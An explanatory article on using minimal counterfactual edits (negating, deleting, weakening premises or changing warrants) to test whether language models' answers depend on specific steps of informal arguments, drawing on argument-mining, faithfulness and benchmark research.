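# Making minimal counterfactual edits to informal arguments

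## What it means to edit one step of an argument

A minimal counterfactual edit changes one thing a text says and leaves the rest alone. Researchers edit arguments this way to find out whether a conclusion depends on a particular step. They give the original and the edited version to a reader or a language model (a program that continues text, such as the one behind a chatbot) and compare the responses. "Counterfactual" means only that the edited version differs from the original; nobody has to believe the edited step.

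Arithmetic is the easiest case. If six crates hold 12 eggs each and 5 eggs are broken, 67 good eggs are left. Changing "six" to "seven" makes the answer 79, which anyone can compute. A reader who still answers 67 has either missed the edited step or not used it.

Now take an argument about a street:

> The city should close Mill Street to cars, because:
>
> (1) shop takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures;
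>
> (2) detours add about two minutes to a drive;
>
> (3) the barriers are already in the budget.

If we change "rose" to "fell" in (1), no rule determines what now follows. One reader will conclude that the city should keep the street open to cars, since closures seem to hurt shops. Another will say only that the case for closing is weaker. Someone who wanted the closure for cleaner air, a reason not given in (1), may not change their mind at all, and it is hard to call that a mistake. It is disputed whether an argument edited in this way has a correct conclusion.

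The steps in the two examples give different kinds of support. Learning that the crates came by boat doesn't change the figure of 67. But the argument for closing Mill Street would weaken if most shops there sold furniture, which customers take home by car, even though all three of its reasons would remain true. *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, uses the standard term "defeasible" for such conclusions. The available information supports them, but people may have to withdraw them when stronger or conflicting reasons turn up.

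### The parts of an argument and of an edit

A premise is a reason somebody offers for a claim, and that claim is the conclusion. In the Mill Street argument the conclusion comes first and the numbered lines are the premises. An unstated assumption, also called a warrant, is what a reader must take for granted for a premise to support the conclusion. Premise (1) needs several. One is that the closures, rather than a warm summer or a new car park, caused the rise in takings. Another is that the shops on Mill Street resemble the shops in those two cities. A third is that the city has reason to care what shops earn.

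The numbering makes the example tidier than most real arguments. As *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) observes, arguments in ordinary language do not come with explicit sets of premises or formal conclusions. Anyone who edits one must first decide what its parts are.

The target change is the one difference in content that the editor intends. When "rose" becomes "fell", the target change is in the direction takings moved. An off-target change is any other difference that the edit makes, in the text or in what readers infer from it. In this example, "because" still introduces the premises, so the writer now appears to recommend a closure because closures cost shops money. Readers may suspect a misprint or irony, and some may also infer that the closures in the nearby cities went badly in other ways. Changing "rose by about 8%" to "did not change" would sound less odd, but it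 would be a different, weaker target change.

A minimal edit is the smallest change to a text that alters one chosen feature of its content. This differs from the definition common in machine learning, which Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, set out as an optimisation problem. A model f gives a text x the label y. The task is to find a text c that lies as close to x as possible and receives a different, chosen label y′:

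minimise dist(x, c), subject to f(c) = y′

If f classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the procedure looks for the fewest word changes that make f classify a positive review as negative. The edit succeeds only if the model's output changes. Someone testing whether a conclusion depends on a premise instead chooses the change first, then checks whether the output changes. The formula also assumes that someone can specify y′. In the egg example y′ is 79, but in the Mill Street example nobody can specify it without further argument.

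Word count is a poor measure of how much an edit changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a two-word change of quantifier, such as from "some" to "nearly all", can change the correct verdict on a claim, while rewriting a paragraph can leave the verdict the same. Staying close to the original is still useful, because the further an edit strays, the more the result depends on matters outside the argument. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) discusses a model that judged a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. A follow-up question asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs, which its reasoning about the hummingbird didn't cover.

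### Where the idea comes from

The method comes from the minimal pair in linguistics. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, so English must treat the two vowels as distinct sounds. Grammarians use pairs of sentences in the same way, and researchers later used such pairs to test language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues with pioneering this approach in 2016. The best-known collection, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates that linguists wrote. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The templates sometimes produced silly sentences, such as one about running around glaciers, but because only one thing changes within a pair, both sentences are equally silly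 and any difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

Even with grammatical minimal pairs, people don't always agree with the intended label. When 20 people voted on each of a sample of the pairs, the majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, while individuals agreed with it 88.6% of the time. The method has since spread to more than a hundred languages, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies the label as its weak point, because native speakers do not share every contrast that a template is supposed to produce. The idea also spread from grammar to tests of meaning, including contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a test item that usually change its correct answer. The same approach can be extended to arguments about policy or ethics, although people agree less about the labels there.

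### Three texts to edit

An editor can test a language model on the Mill Street question by changing the description of the case, an argument the model reads, or the reasoning the model writes. Changing "rose" to "fell" serves a different purpose in each.

The description of a case is the material a model receives before it answers, which here might be a briefing with traffic counts and the sales figures from the nearby cities. Editing it shows which facts affect the model's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *Would this change your answer?* to explain a coding mistake. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function returns. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could return. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one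 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

Edits to the case can also test a model's own stated reason. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among candidates and state what a rejected one lacked. If the stated reason was that a film's profile did not mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile. With three models and four candidates, the missing fact affected the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did, but a repeat with three other models did not confirm this. Irrelevant sentences also affected the choice, and in one version of the test they did so more when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had never mentioned.

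When a model assesses somebody else's argument, editing the argument tests whether the model's verdict depends on the argument's content. Chen and colleagues tested seven models this way, using them to judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style, and change it when the claim itself becomes too broad or too confident. The judges kept their verdict after about 94% of the style edits, so they would have looked reliable if only stability had been tested. But they changed their verdict in only about 32% of the cases where human annotators had found that the edit altered the claim's relation to its evidence.

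To test whether a model's answer depends on a step in the reasoning it writes before answering, often called its chain of thought, an editor stops the model partway, replaces a sentence and lets it continue. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with chains of lookups among invented words, where replacing one word implied a specific new answer. In the larger of their two small models, the answer changed to the predicted word in 88.2% of cases. When they altered the model's internal activity at the same steps and left the text unchanged, the answer changed to the predicted word in 76.9% of cases. Editing text may therefore overstate how much a model relied on a step, since the model can reread the altered words and follow them.

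This kind of edit also needs access to the model's reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used twelve open models, partly because the providers of closed models often block changes to the reasoning text. When the researchers put the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, closed models frequently treated it as the user's writing.

Whether the three texts agree also matters. If takings rose according to the briefing, and the editor changes the model's reasoning to state that they fell, the two texts contradict each other. The model may then use the briefing to correct the figure. If it does, an unchanged final answer would not show that the figure was irrelevant.

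### Why it matters whether the stated reasons count

Suppose a model advises the city to close Mill Street and gives the sales figures as its reason. Its explanation is faithful to the degree that the advice depends on those figures. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program made the prediction. They thought this might be the worst case. They also argued against sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful, since every explanation leaves something out, and proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

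A city official who believes that the advice rests on sales figures will have somebody verify those figures. If the model would have recommended closure whatever the figures were, that effort is wasted and nobody examines the real basis for the advice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from driving. A car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. The paper estimates that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning is faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

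Barez and colleagues describe a simple test in which a step counts as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. This test is somewhat too strict for informal arguments. A model may have several reasons that are each sufficient on their own, so removing any one of them won't change the conclusion. Something similar happens even in arithmetic. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". They explain such results partly by redundancy, since a model can reach the same answer by more than one internal route.

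Reading the reasoning is a poor way to judge which steps matter, though it takes less work than editing them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined two similar sentences from a model's work on a geometry problem, both about whether it had made an error. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Asking the model beforehand also works badly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models name in advance the questions on which their forecasts would depend. Those questions were a worse match than a random shuffle for the points on which the forecasts later disagreed.

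### The decisions in order

A person who wants to edit the Mill Street argument has six things to settle, and the early choices limit the later ones.

1. What are the parts of the argument, and how do they connect? Premise (2) is hardly a reason to close a street. It answers an objection that drivers would raise, so an edit to it should not have the same effect as an edit to (1).
2. What should change? The editor could reverse the sales figure, shrink it from 8% to 1%, or leave it alone and go after an unstated assumption, for instance by turning the "two nearby cities" into two seaside resorts.
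3. What would count as the right response? The editor writes this expected result down before the test. For the eggs it is a number. For Mill Street it may be only a direction label, which says that the conclusion gains or loses support.
4. Which words will make the change, and who will write them, a person or a model?
5. Did anything else change along the way? Here the awkward "because" would come to light.
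6. What does the outcome mean? To answer that, the tester also needs a neutral edit, a change of similar size that should not matter to the conclusion.

The neutral edit is easy to leave out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a single sentence to the reasoning of a model that was choosing moves on a grid. A sentence recommending the model's second choice usually made it switch, but a neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, also changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. If "fell" changed one answer in ten about Mill Street, the tester would need to know how often a harmless rewording does the same before concluding much.

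## Finding the premises, the unstated assumptions and the links

Before changing a sentence in an argument, an editor needs to know which other sentences depend on it. Suppose the Mill Street argument continued with "(4) so the shopkeepers will support the closure". If the editor changed "rose" to "fell" in (1), line (4) would lose its support too, and a reader who turned against the closure might be reacting to either loss. An editor who had listed the four lines as separate reasons would not expect this. A map of the argument, which records which lines support which, shows this dependence.

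Computational linguists use the term "argument mining" for extracting such a map from a text. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, divide it into three steps: marking off the parts of the text that belong to the argument, labeling each part as a conclusion or a premise, and linking the parts by support or attack (one statement attacks another if it counts against it). Some researchers add a fourth step, writing down what the text leaves unstated. Many texts lack the signposts that make the Mill Street argument easy to label.

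Trained annotators agree only partly on these steps. In a study by Stab and Gurevych, three annotators independently mapped the same 80 student essays. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), was 0.88 for the essay's main position, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for claims that bear directly on the main position. When one annotator labelled a sentence as such a claim, another labelled it a premise 31% of the time.

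Annotators agreed on support links with a kappa of 0.71, but when one annotator saw one statement as supporting another, a second annotator saw no link 39% of the time. They agreed less on what a premise supports when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of reasons. For an editor, a wrong link is worse than a wrong label, because the editor uses the links to predict where the effects of an edit should appear.

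### Toulmin's scheme and the unstated assumptions

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme that divides an argument into six roles, rather than just premises and conclusion. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these roles in a program that lets people and language models edit arguments together. The roles apply to premise (1) of the Mill Street argument as follows.

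| Role | What it does | Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The city should close the street to cars |
| Grounds | Give the evidence (the premise) | Takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures |
| Warrant | Connects the grounds to the claim (the unstated assumption) | A closure would do the same for shops here, and the city should want that |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Mill Street has the same mix of shops as the streets in those cities |
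| Qualifier | Limits the claim's strength or scope | "Probably", or "on Saturdays" |
| Rebuttal | Names a condition under which the claim may fail | Unless most of the shops sell furniture |

The original text contains only the claim and the grounds, so the editor has to supply the other four.

In Vink and colleagues' program, backing can support only a warrant, while a rebuttal can challenge the claim, the grounds or the warrant. On Mill Street, "fire engines need the road" would challenge the claim, and "the sales figures are wrong" would challenge the grounds. The point about furniture shops challenges the warrant, a kind of attack that argument theorists call an undercut. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who infers from a wet lawn that it rained. If they learn that the sprinkler ran overnight, the lawn is still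 wet, but it no longer gives them a reason to believe it rained.

Premise (2), the reply to drivers who would object to detours, fits none of the six roles well. A map with attack links can represent it, where the objection attacks the conclusion and (2) attacks the objection.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, note that any argument becomes logically valid if we add the warrant "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". Validity therefore cannot show that a reconstruction is faithful. This warrant is also useless to an editor, because denying it only amounts to saying that the argument fails. Pastor and Oostdijk told their annotators to reject such fillers and to look for a recognisable pattern of reasoning. In one of their examples, a person refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day.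 The annotator supplies "Vaccines cause infertility", which is false but specific enough to edit.

Language models can also propose these missing steps. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, had DeepSeek v3.2 supply premises linking the two statements in each of a set of pairs from 112 short argumentative texts. Software then translated the statements into logical formulas and checked whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. It classified at best 42.6% of the pairs correctly with no added premises, about 51% with one and 55.5% with four. Guessing would give about 33%. The improvement is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers told DeepSeek beforehand whether each pair was a case of support or contradiction.

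One of their examples shows why the choice of missing step matters. The premise is that landfills smell, and the conclusion is that they are a bad way to handle trash. When asked for a single step, the model supplied the assumption that odour itself harms the environment. When asked for a longer chain, it went from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, polluted air and damage to health. Adding that the gases are harmless would break the longer chain but would not affect the single-step version.

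### Joint and independent support

Premises support a conclusion jointly (a "linked" argument) when each needs the others, and independently (a "convergent" argument) when each counts on its own. "Takings rose in two nearby cities" and "Mill Street has similar shops" work jointly, because the similarity is a reason for a closure only if the other shops did better. "The air would be cleaner" is an independent reason, because it counts whether or not sales go up.

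According to *Linked Argumentation*, the philosopher Douglas Walton pointed out that the two kinds of support call for different refutations. Showing that one joint premise is false refutes the whole argument. Independent reasons need separate answers, and the arguer can give up one reason and keep the rest.

The effect of an edit depends on the same difference. If we simplify by treating support as all or nothing, P and Q jointly support a conclusion when both are needed and together are enough (P ∧ Q). They support it independently when either is enough alone (P ∨ Q). Making P false removes the support in the joint case, but in the independent case Q still supports the conclusion.

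If a model still recommends closing Mill Street after an edit to a joint premise, it probably wasn't relying on that group of premises. If the edited premise was independent, the model may have relied on it before the edit and on the other reason afterwards. The editor can test this with four versions of the argument: one with both reasons, one with each reason alone, and one with neither. A model that recommends closure in every version except the one with neither treats either reason as sufficient. Five independent reasons would need 32 versions, so knowing in advance which premises belong together saves work.

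The distinction is hard to apply. *The Linked Convergent Distinction* (2014) calls it intuitively clear but difficult to spell out, and argues that it applies primarily to kinds of support and only derivatively to arguments or premises. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, discusses an argument that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Each observation supports the conclusion by itself, and the two together make other explanations less likely, so the premises can reasonably be read as either convergent or linked. Stab and Gurevych left the distinction out of their maps because later analysis could settle it, but an editor has to settle it before predicting the effect of an edit.

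Using the map to predict the effect of an edit is also somewhat circular. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) reports that scholars distinguish linked from convergent structures by revising a premise and judging how the strength of the argument changes, which is already a mental counterfactual edit. If the analyst misjudges the revision, the map will be wrong, and so will any prediction the editor bases on it.

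### How well language models do it

Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that turns a text into a graph of its argument by giving a language model one small task at a time. The model lists the components, picks the main conclusion, and then works outwards from it, identifying what supports or attacks each statement. In response to later prompts, it sorts premises into joint and independent ones, adds unstated premises and identifies undercuts. The researchers tried the system on 42 short arguments that a textbook's author had already diagrammed.

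The system found the right main conclusion in 92.5% of cases. About 81% of the links were correct, counting only arguments in which the system and the textbook shared at least two components. The F1 score for finding components was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. Two annotators rated the unstated premises at 2.86 out of 3 on average, and the sorting into joint and independent premises at 2.85.

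Even well-rated graphs can mislead an editor. One of the system's graphs covers an argument that thieves must have taken the short corridor because a guard in the long one saw nothing. The system added five unstated premises, and four of them are variations on the idea that a well-trained guard stays awake and notices people. An editor who negated one of the four would leave much the same assumption in the other three. The researchers also found that the graphs varied considerably from one run to the next, and they suggest generating several and picking the most coherent.

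The system did far worse on longer texts by the usual measure. In student essays, its F1 score was 0.33 for components and close to zero for links. The low component score came mostly from the scoring rule, which requires the system to mark exactly the same words as the human annotators. When the researchers accepted a looser match of about 60% overlap, the score rose to around 0.82. Exact boundaries matter little to someone who only wants to know what the premises are. Finding the links remained hard even when the researchers gave the system the correct components. It then scored only 0.23 for links in the essays, compared with 0.52 in short medical abstracts.

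*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into 46 tasks and tests eleven models on them. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, was the best at argument mining, scoring 0.54 with instructions alone and 0.60 with four worked examples. On one mining task, marking off the argumentative passages in web texts, it scored 0.21, again under an exact-match rule. The best model that the researchers trained specifically for this task reached only 0.27.

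The models did much better when they only had to recognise an unstated assumption. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.91 at choosing the right one of two possible warrants for a claim, while guessing would score about 0.5. When told to reason step by step, it scored only 0.55, but it sometimes didn't follow the required answer format, so the drop may be a poor measure of its grasp of arguments.

Format also accounts for much of the result in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026). The paper tested twelve models on material from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The models had to recover either an argument's conclusion from its premises or its premises from its conclusion. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, and every model did better at recovering premises.

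Kierans and colleagues then read one model's reasoning to see where it lost points. The model often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one. It also split compound claims in two, and the automatic judge gave no credit for the halves. When the researchers told the models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions, and other models made similar gains. With the best prompt for each model, all five in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68. The researchers call this an optimistic ceiling, since they picked the prompts after seeing the results. Using a single improved prompt for all the models raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

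These gains are only partly available in practice, because someone mapping a new argument doesn't know in advance how many premises it has. The arguments may also have been in the models' training data. Removing the source passage barely hurt the models' ability to recover conclusions and often improved it, which Kierans and colleagues attribute to the models having memorized well-known arguments. Memorization wouldn't help with an argument about a local street. Nobody has measured how well people do on the same questions, and the judge's agreement with a human rater was only moderate (kappa 0.52).

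### When a text allows several maps

The main difficulty is that one text often allows several defensible reconstructions, and better models would not remove it. Pastor and Oostdijk asked annotators to find arguments with an unstated part in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Agreement on whether a tweet contained one was 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches, depending mainly on who was in the team. Some of the disagreement was error, as annotators reported that their work got worse after about two hours a day. But annotators also gave different, equally adequate reconstructions of the same tweet, sometimes under the same label.

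Other studies found the same. For *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), annotators looked at each other's work wherever they had disagreed. They judged the disagreement acceptable in 78 of 145 cases, mostly because the link had more than one reading or someone had made a small mistake. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) describes disagreement over where one premise stops and the next begins. In one example, a parent writes that they chose public schools because they care about their children's ties to the community and about the culture they live in. One annotator treated the whole passage as a single premise.

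It is safest to edit only what all the reasonable maps of an argument share. One tweet in Pastor and Oostdijk's collection accuses the authorities of using false data to recommend a COVID vaccine for children. Three annotators mapped it differently. One supplied the assumption that using false data would be an outrage, another saw a hidden agenda of control, and the third found nothing unstated. All three maps include the false data as a premise, so an editor could change that premise and expect an effect on any of them. Only one includes the complaint that the authorities want no further studies, so editing it would test only one reading of the tweet.

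A drawback of this rule is that the parts everyone agrees on tend to be explicit, while the tester may most want to examine the disputed unstated assumptions. In that case the editor can keep several maps, write down an expected result for each before the test, and report the outcome against each. Two people working separately will give a better idea of the range of readings than repeated runs of one model. Kierans and colleagues had a single model draft all their reference arguments, and warn that the set may reflect only the arguments this model would find.

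In the Mill Street argument, everyone would probably agree that (1) supports the closure. The role of premise (3), that the barriers are already in the budget, is less clear. It may be a modest reason for the closure, or it may only answer the objection that the closure would cost too much. Suppose the editor changes it to "the barriers are not in the budget". On the first reading, the argument loses a modest reason, and the sales figures still support the closure. On the second, the objection about cost is unanswered and might defeat the proposal. If a model then advises against the closure, its answer fits the second reading better, and the tester should report that instead of calling the answer right or wrong.

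## Choosing what kind of change to make

In formal logic, an editor negates a premise P by writing ¬P, and the rules for ¬ determine what follows. Informal arguments have no such operator, but an editor can do a similar job in five ways: negate a premise, delete it, weaken it, change the unstated assumption behind it, or add a defeater, which is new information that weakens the inference without contradicting any premise. The table shows each edit applied to premise (1) of the Mill Street argument, that shop takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures.

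| Edit | What the argument now contains | Effect on the case for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Negate | Takings fell by about 8% | The sales figures count against it |
| Delete | Nothing about takings | It has one reason fewer |
| Weaken | Takings rose by about 1% | The sales figures count for less |
| Change the assumption | Takings rose by about 8%, at the expense of shops in neighbouring streets | The same rise may now count against it |
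| Add a defeater | Takings rose by about 8%, but most shops on Mill Street sell furniture | The rise is a poorer guide to what would happen here |

### Negating a premise

A strict negation is usually less specific than an editor wants. "It is not true that takings rose by about 8%" would be true if takings had fallen, stayed level or risen by 20%, and a 20% rise would strengthen the argument. "Takings fell by about 8%" is more specific. It is a contrary of the original premise, meaning that the two cannot both be true but can both be false. Most premises have many contraries, so the editor has to choose one.

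The simplest edit to automate is inserting "not". Bilu, Hershcovich and Slonim (2015), in *Automatic Claim Negation*, studied how well this works for claims about debatable topics. Five annotators looked at 200 claims. By majority vote, 128 could be negated just by adding or removing "no", "not" or "does not". Another 37 needed more rewriting, 25 had no clear negation, and the votes on the other ten were split. One claim that is hard to negate is that people keep dying at a high rate, largely for lack of aid. An opponent could deny either that people keep dying at a high rate or that lack of aid is the main reason.

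The researchers then wrote a program that finds the first suitable verb in a claim. The program removes "not" if it appears beside the verb, and otherwise inserts "not", "does not" or "do not". They ran it on 1,240 claims and had five people judge each result. About 96% of the negations were grammatical, 85% were clear and 79% meant the opposite of the original. Only 50% were usable, meaning that someone could plausibly use them to rebut the claim.

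Many of the unusable negations are correct opposites that nobody would defend. For example, the program turns the claim that a selection process should not rest on an arbitrary or irrelevant criterion into a recommendation that it should. It turns the claim that affirmative action fails to achieve its goals and has undesirable side effects into a claim that it fails but has desirable side effects. Words like "arbitrary" and "undesirable" already express a judgment. A real opponent would dispute the description and argue that the criterion is relevant, but the program keeps the description and reverses the recommendation.

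In other cases the "not" goes in the wrong place. A claim that children who fail to exercise regularly are at greater risk of obesity can easily become one about children who "do not fail" to exercise, which isn't its opposite. The program also changes "countries must be prepared to allow open borders" to "must not be prepared", which is a prohibition, when the opposite is that they need not be prepared.

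The number of negations judged usable depends on what annotators are asked. In the first study, they considered whether a negation would be plausible in a debate, and only 47 of the 200 claims had a usable one. The 50% figure came from a later version that showed annotators a specific negation and mentioned rebutting the original claim. Even then, pairs of annotators agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.43). Longer claims were less likely to have usable negations, so it helps to split a compound premise before negating it.

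An editor can use an unconvincing premise, but one that nobody would assert can make readers suspect a misprint, as "because takings fell" does.

Another problem with compound premises is that negating one part may not change whether the whole is true. In the fact-checking dataset *FactKG* (2023), adding a negation to a true claim always made it false, but the effect on a false claim depended on where the negation went. Suppose takings rose after a closure but visitor numbers did not. The claim "Takings rose and visitor numbers rose" is then false. Negating the part about visitors makes it true, while negating the part about takings leaves it false.

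Replacing a word often sounds more natural than inserting "not". *COVID-Fact* (2021) made false versions of claims about the pandemic this way, for instance by changing "prevent the spread" to "facilitate the spread". The replacement isn't always an opposite. One edit changed "rare allergic reactions" to "systemic allergic reactions", but a reaction can be both rare and systemic. People make similar edits to each other's claims online. In *Fixed That for You*, Hidey and McKeown (2019) collected pairs of Reddit comments to teach a program to produce contrasting claims.

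More recent work leaves the choice of words to a language model. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests search systems using pairs of documents that differ in one claim. To make each pair, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a negated version of a claim, found the passage in a document that supported the original, and rewrote only that passage. In one document, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal to say that the count often remains elevated. The model sorted its negations into six types, including reversed outcomes, changed quantities and antonyms.

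Two people checked 120 of the pairs. One judged that the negated claim contradicted the original in 90% of cases, and the other in 78%. They differed more on whether the edited document no longer supported the original claim (88% and 58%). A document may support a claim in several places, so rewriting one passage may not remove all the support.

Asking a second model to confirm a contradiction is a weak safeguard. Gemma-4-31B agreed with Llama only 53% of the time on whether an original claim and its negation could both be true, which is close to chance (kappa = 0.05). Abrishamchian and colleagues call this judgement subjective. Even in the blood count example, both claims could be true if the count stayed elevated for a while and then returned to normal.

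### Deleting or weakening a premise

An editor who deletes a premise doesn't have to choose an opposite for it. Deletion removes a reason for the conclusion without adding one against it, so it should usually have a smaller effect than negation. The two edits also test different things. If a model recommends closing Mill Street with or without the sales figures, but opposes the closure when the figures show a fall, it may be treating bad sales as an objection without relying on good sales as a reason.

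Deletion often fails because readers fill the gap. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) explains that writers leave out what they take for granted, and readers use common sense to supply it. If the editor deletes the line saying that the barriers are already in the budget, many readers will assume that a city proposing a closure can pay for it, so their conclusion will stay the same even if they care about the cost. Language models can fill gaps too, which may be what happened in the square root example.

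One remedy is to state the gap, for example by writing "nobody has measured takings after closures elsewhere". This stops readers from assuming a rise, but some may take the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. The editor should also look for leftovers, such as a "this" that refers to the deleted sentence or a list that jumps from (2) to (4).

Weakening keeps the premise but reduces its degree, scope or certainty. An edit might change a rise in takings from 8% to 1%, from two cities to one, or from "rose" to "may have risen". People also argue this way. *LPAttack* (2022), a scheme for labelling counterarguments, notes that counterarguments often suggest a problem could be made less severe instead of denying it. For example, if someone wants to abolish homework because it teaches students to wait for instructions, a reply might be that teachers could leave some assignments open. Weakened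 premises usually sound natural, even when they are poor reasons, as in "close the street because takings rose by about 1%".

A small change may not alter a yes-or-no answer. A model might rely heavily on the sales figures and still recommend closure after a 6% rise. A tester can instead ask the model to rate how strong the case is, or run several versions with rises of 8%, 4%, 1% and 0%. If the rating falls with the sales figure, the figure probably matters, even if the recommendation never changes.

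Small words can add off-target changes here. "Rose by only 1%" implies that the rise is disappointing, and "rose in one of the two cities" suggests that takings didn't rise in the other. An edit's effect also depends on where the statement sits in the argument map, since weakening a statement can strengthen the conclusion. For example, if the detours in premise (2) add ten seconds instead of two minutes, the case for closure improves.

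### Changing the unstated assumption

An editor can also keep the premise and change what connects it to the conclusion. Habernal and colleagues built a test from such changes, starting from the idea that the same reason can often support opposite claims, depending on what the reader takes for granted. In one of their examples, somebody argues that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. This reason supports a ban if most house cats face enemies, but gives some support to keeping the practice legal if most don't.

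Each test item has a reason R, a claim C, a warrant W and an alternative warrant AW, which fit together as follows:

R and W support C

R and AW support not-C

The person or program taking the test sees R, C and the two warrants in random order, and has to choose W. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The items came from readers' comments in the *New York Times* debate section. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, did most of the work in eight steps:

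1. They read 5,000 comments and found 2,884 that took a side.
2. They marked 5,119 passages that gave reasons.
3. They rewrote the reasons briefly, which left 4,294 after they removed wrongly marked ones.
4. They judged which side each reason favoured. The researchers kept 1,955 that clearly favoured the commenter's own side.
5. They tried to write an alternative warrant that would make the reason support the opposite claim, or marked this as impossible. They produced 5,342, often several for one reason.
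6. Given the alternative warrant and the opposite claim, other workers had to pick out the real reason from a decoy. This left 3,791, which they also rated for how logical they were.
7. For the 2,613 with the best ratings, workers changed the alternative warrant as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. This gave 2,447 pairs.
8. Workers checked that only one of the two warrants fitted, and an expert settled disputed cases. The final set has 1,970 items.

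Writing the alternative first helps an editor see what an argument assumes, because it requires using the same evidence for the opposite conclusion. For Mill Street, someone trying to use the rise in takings against the closure might suggest that neighbouring streets lost customers. The original argument therefore assumes that the extra spending was not diverted from those streets, which a supporter of the closure may never have considered.

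The method does not work for every argument. Habernal and colleagues found that some reasons already contain the arguer's position. If the reason for closing Mill Street is that the closure would right an old wrong, it is hard to think of an assumption that would make this a reason to keep the street open. Attempts to write one produce either nonsense or a rebuttal such as "Fire engines need the road", which counts against the closure but does not make the old wrong count against it. The editor then has to choose another kind of edit.

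Some items in the finished set change more than they should. In one argument, the claim is that 3-D printing will change the world, and the reason is that economic growth needs innovation. The alternative warrant is that there is no innovation in 3-D printing since it is unsustainable. The warrant made from it is that there is innovation in 3-D printing and it is sustainable, so a reader could choose between the two based on either innovation or sustainability.

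In a test, 173 people averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made little difference. The best program in the original paper scored 56%.

A year later BERT, an early language model from Google, reached 77% in its best run. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that it had done so by picking up on words in the warrants. In 64% of items, the word "not" appeared in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the right answer 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, it still reached 71%. Adding only the reasons brought the best run to 75%, and adding only the claims brought it to 73%. They concluded that such cues accounted for the whole result.

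The problem may come partly from how the crowdworkers wrote the warrants. They made each correct warrant by changing an alternative one as little as possible, and adding "not" is often the smallest change.

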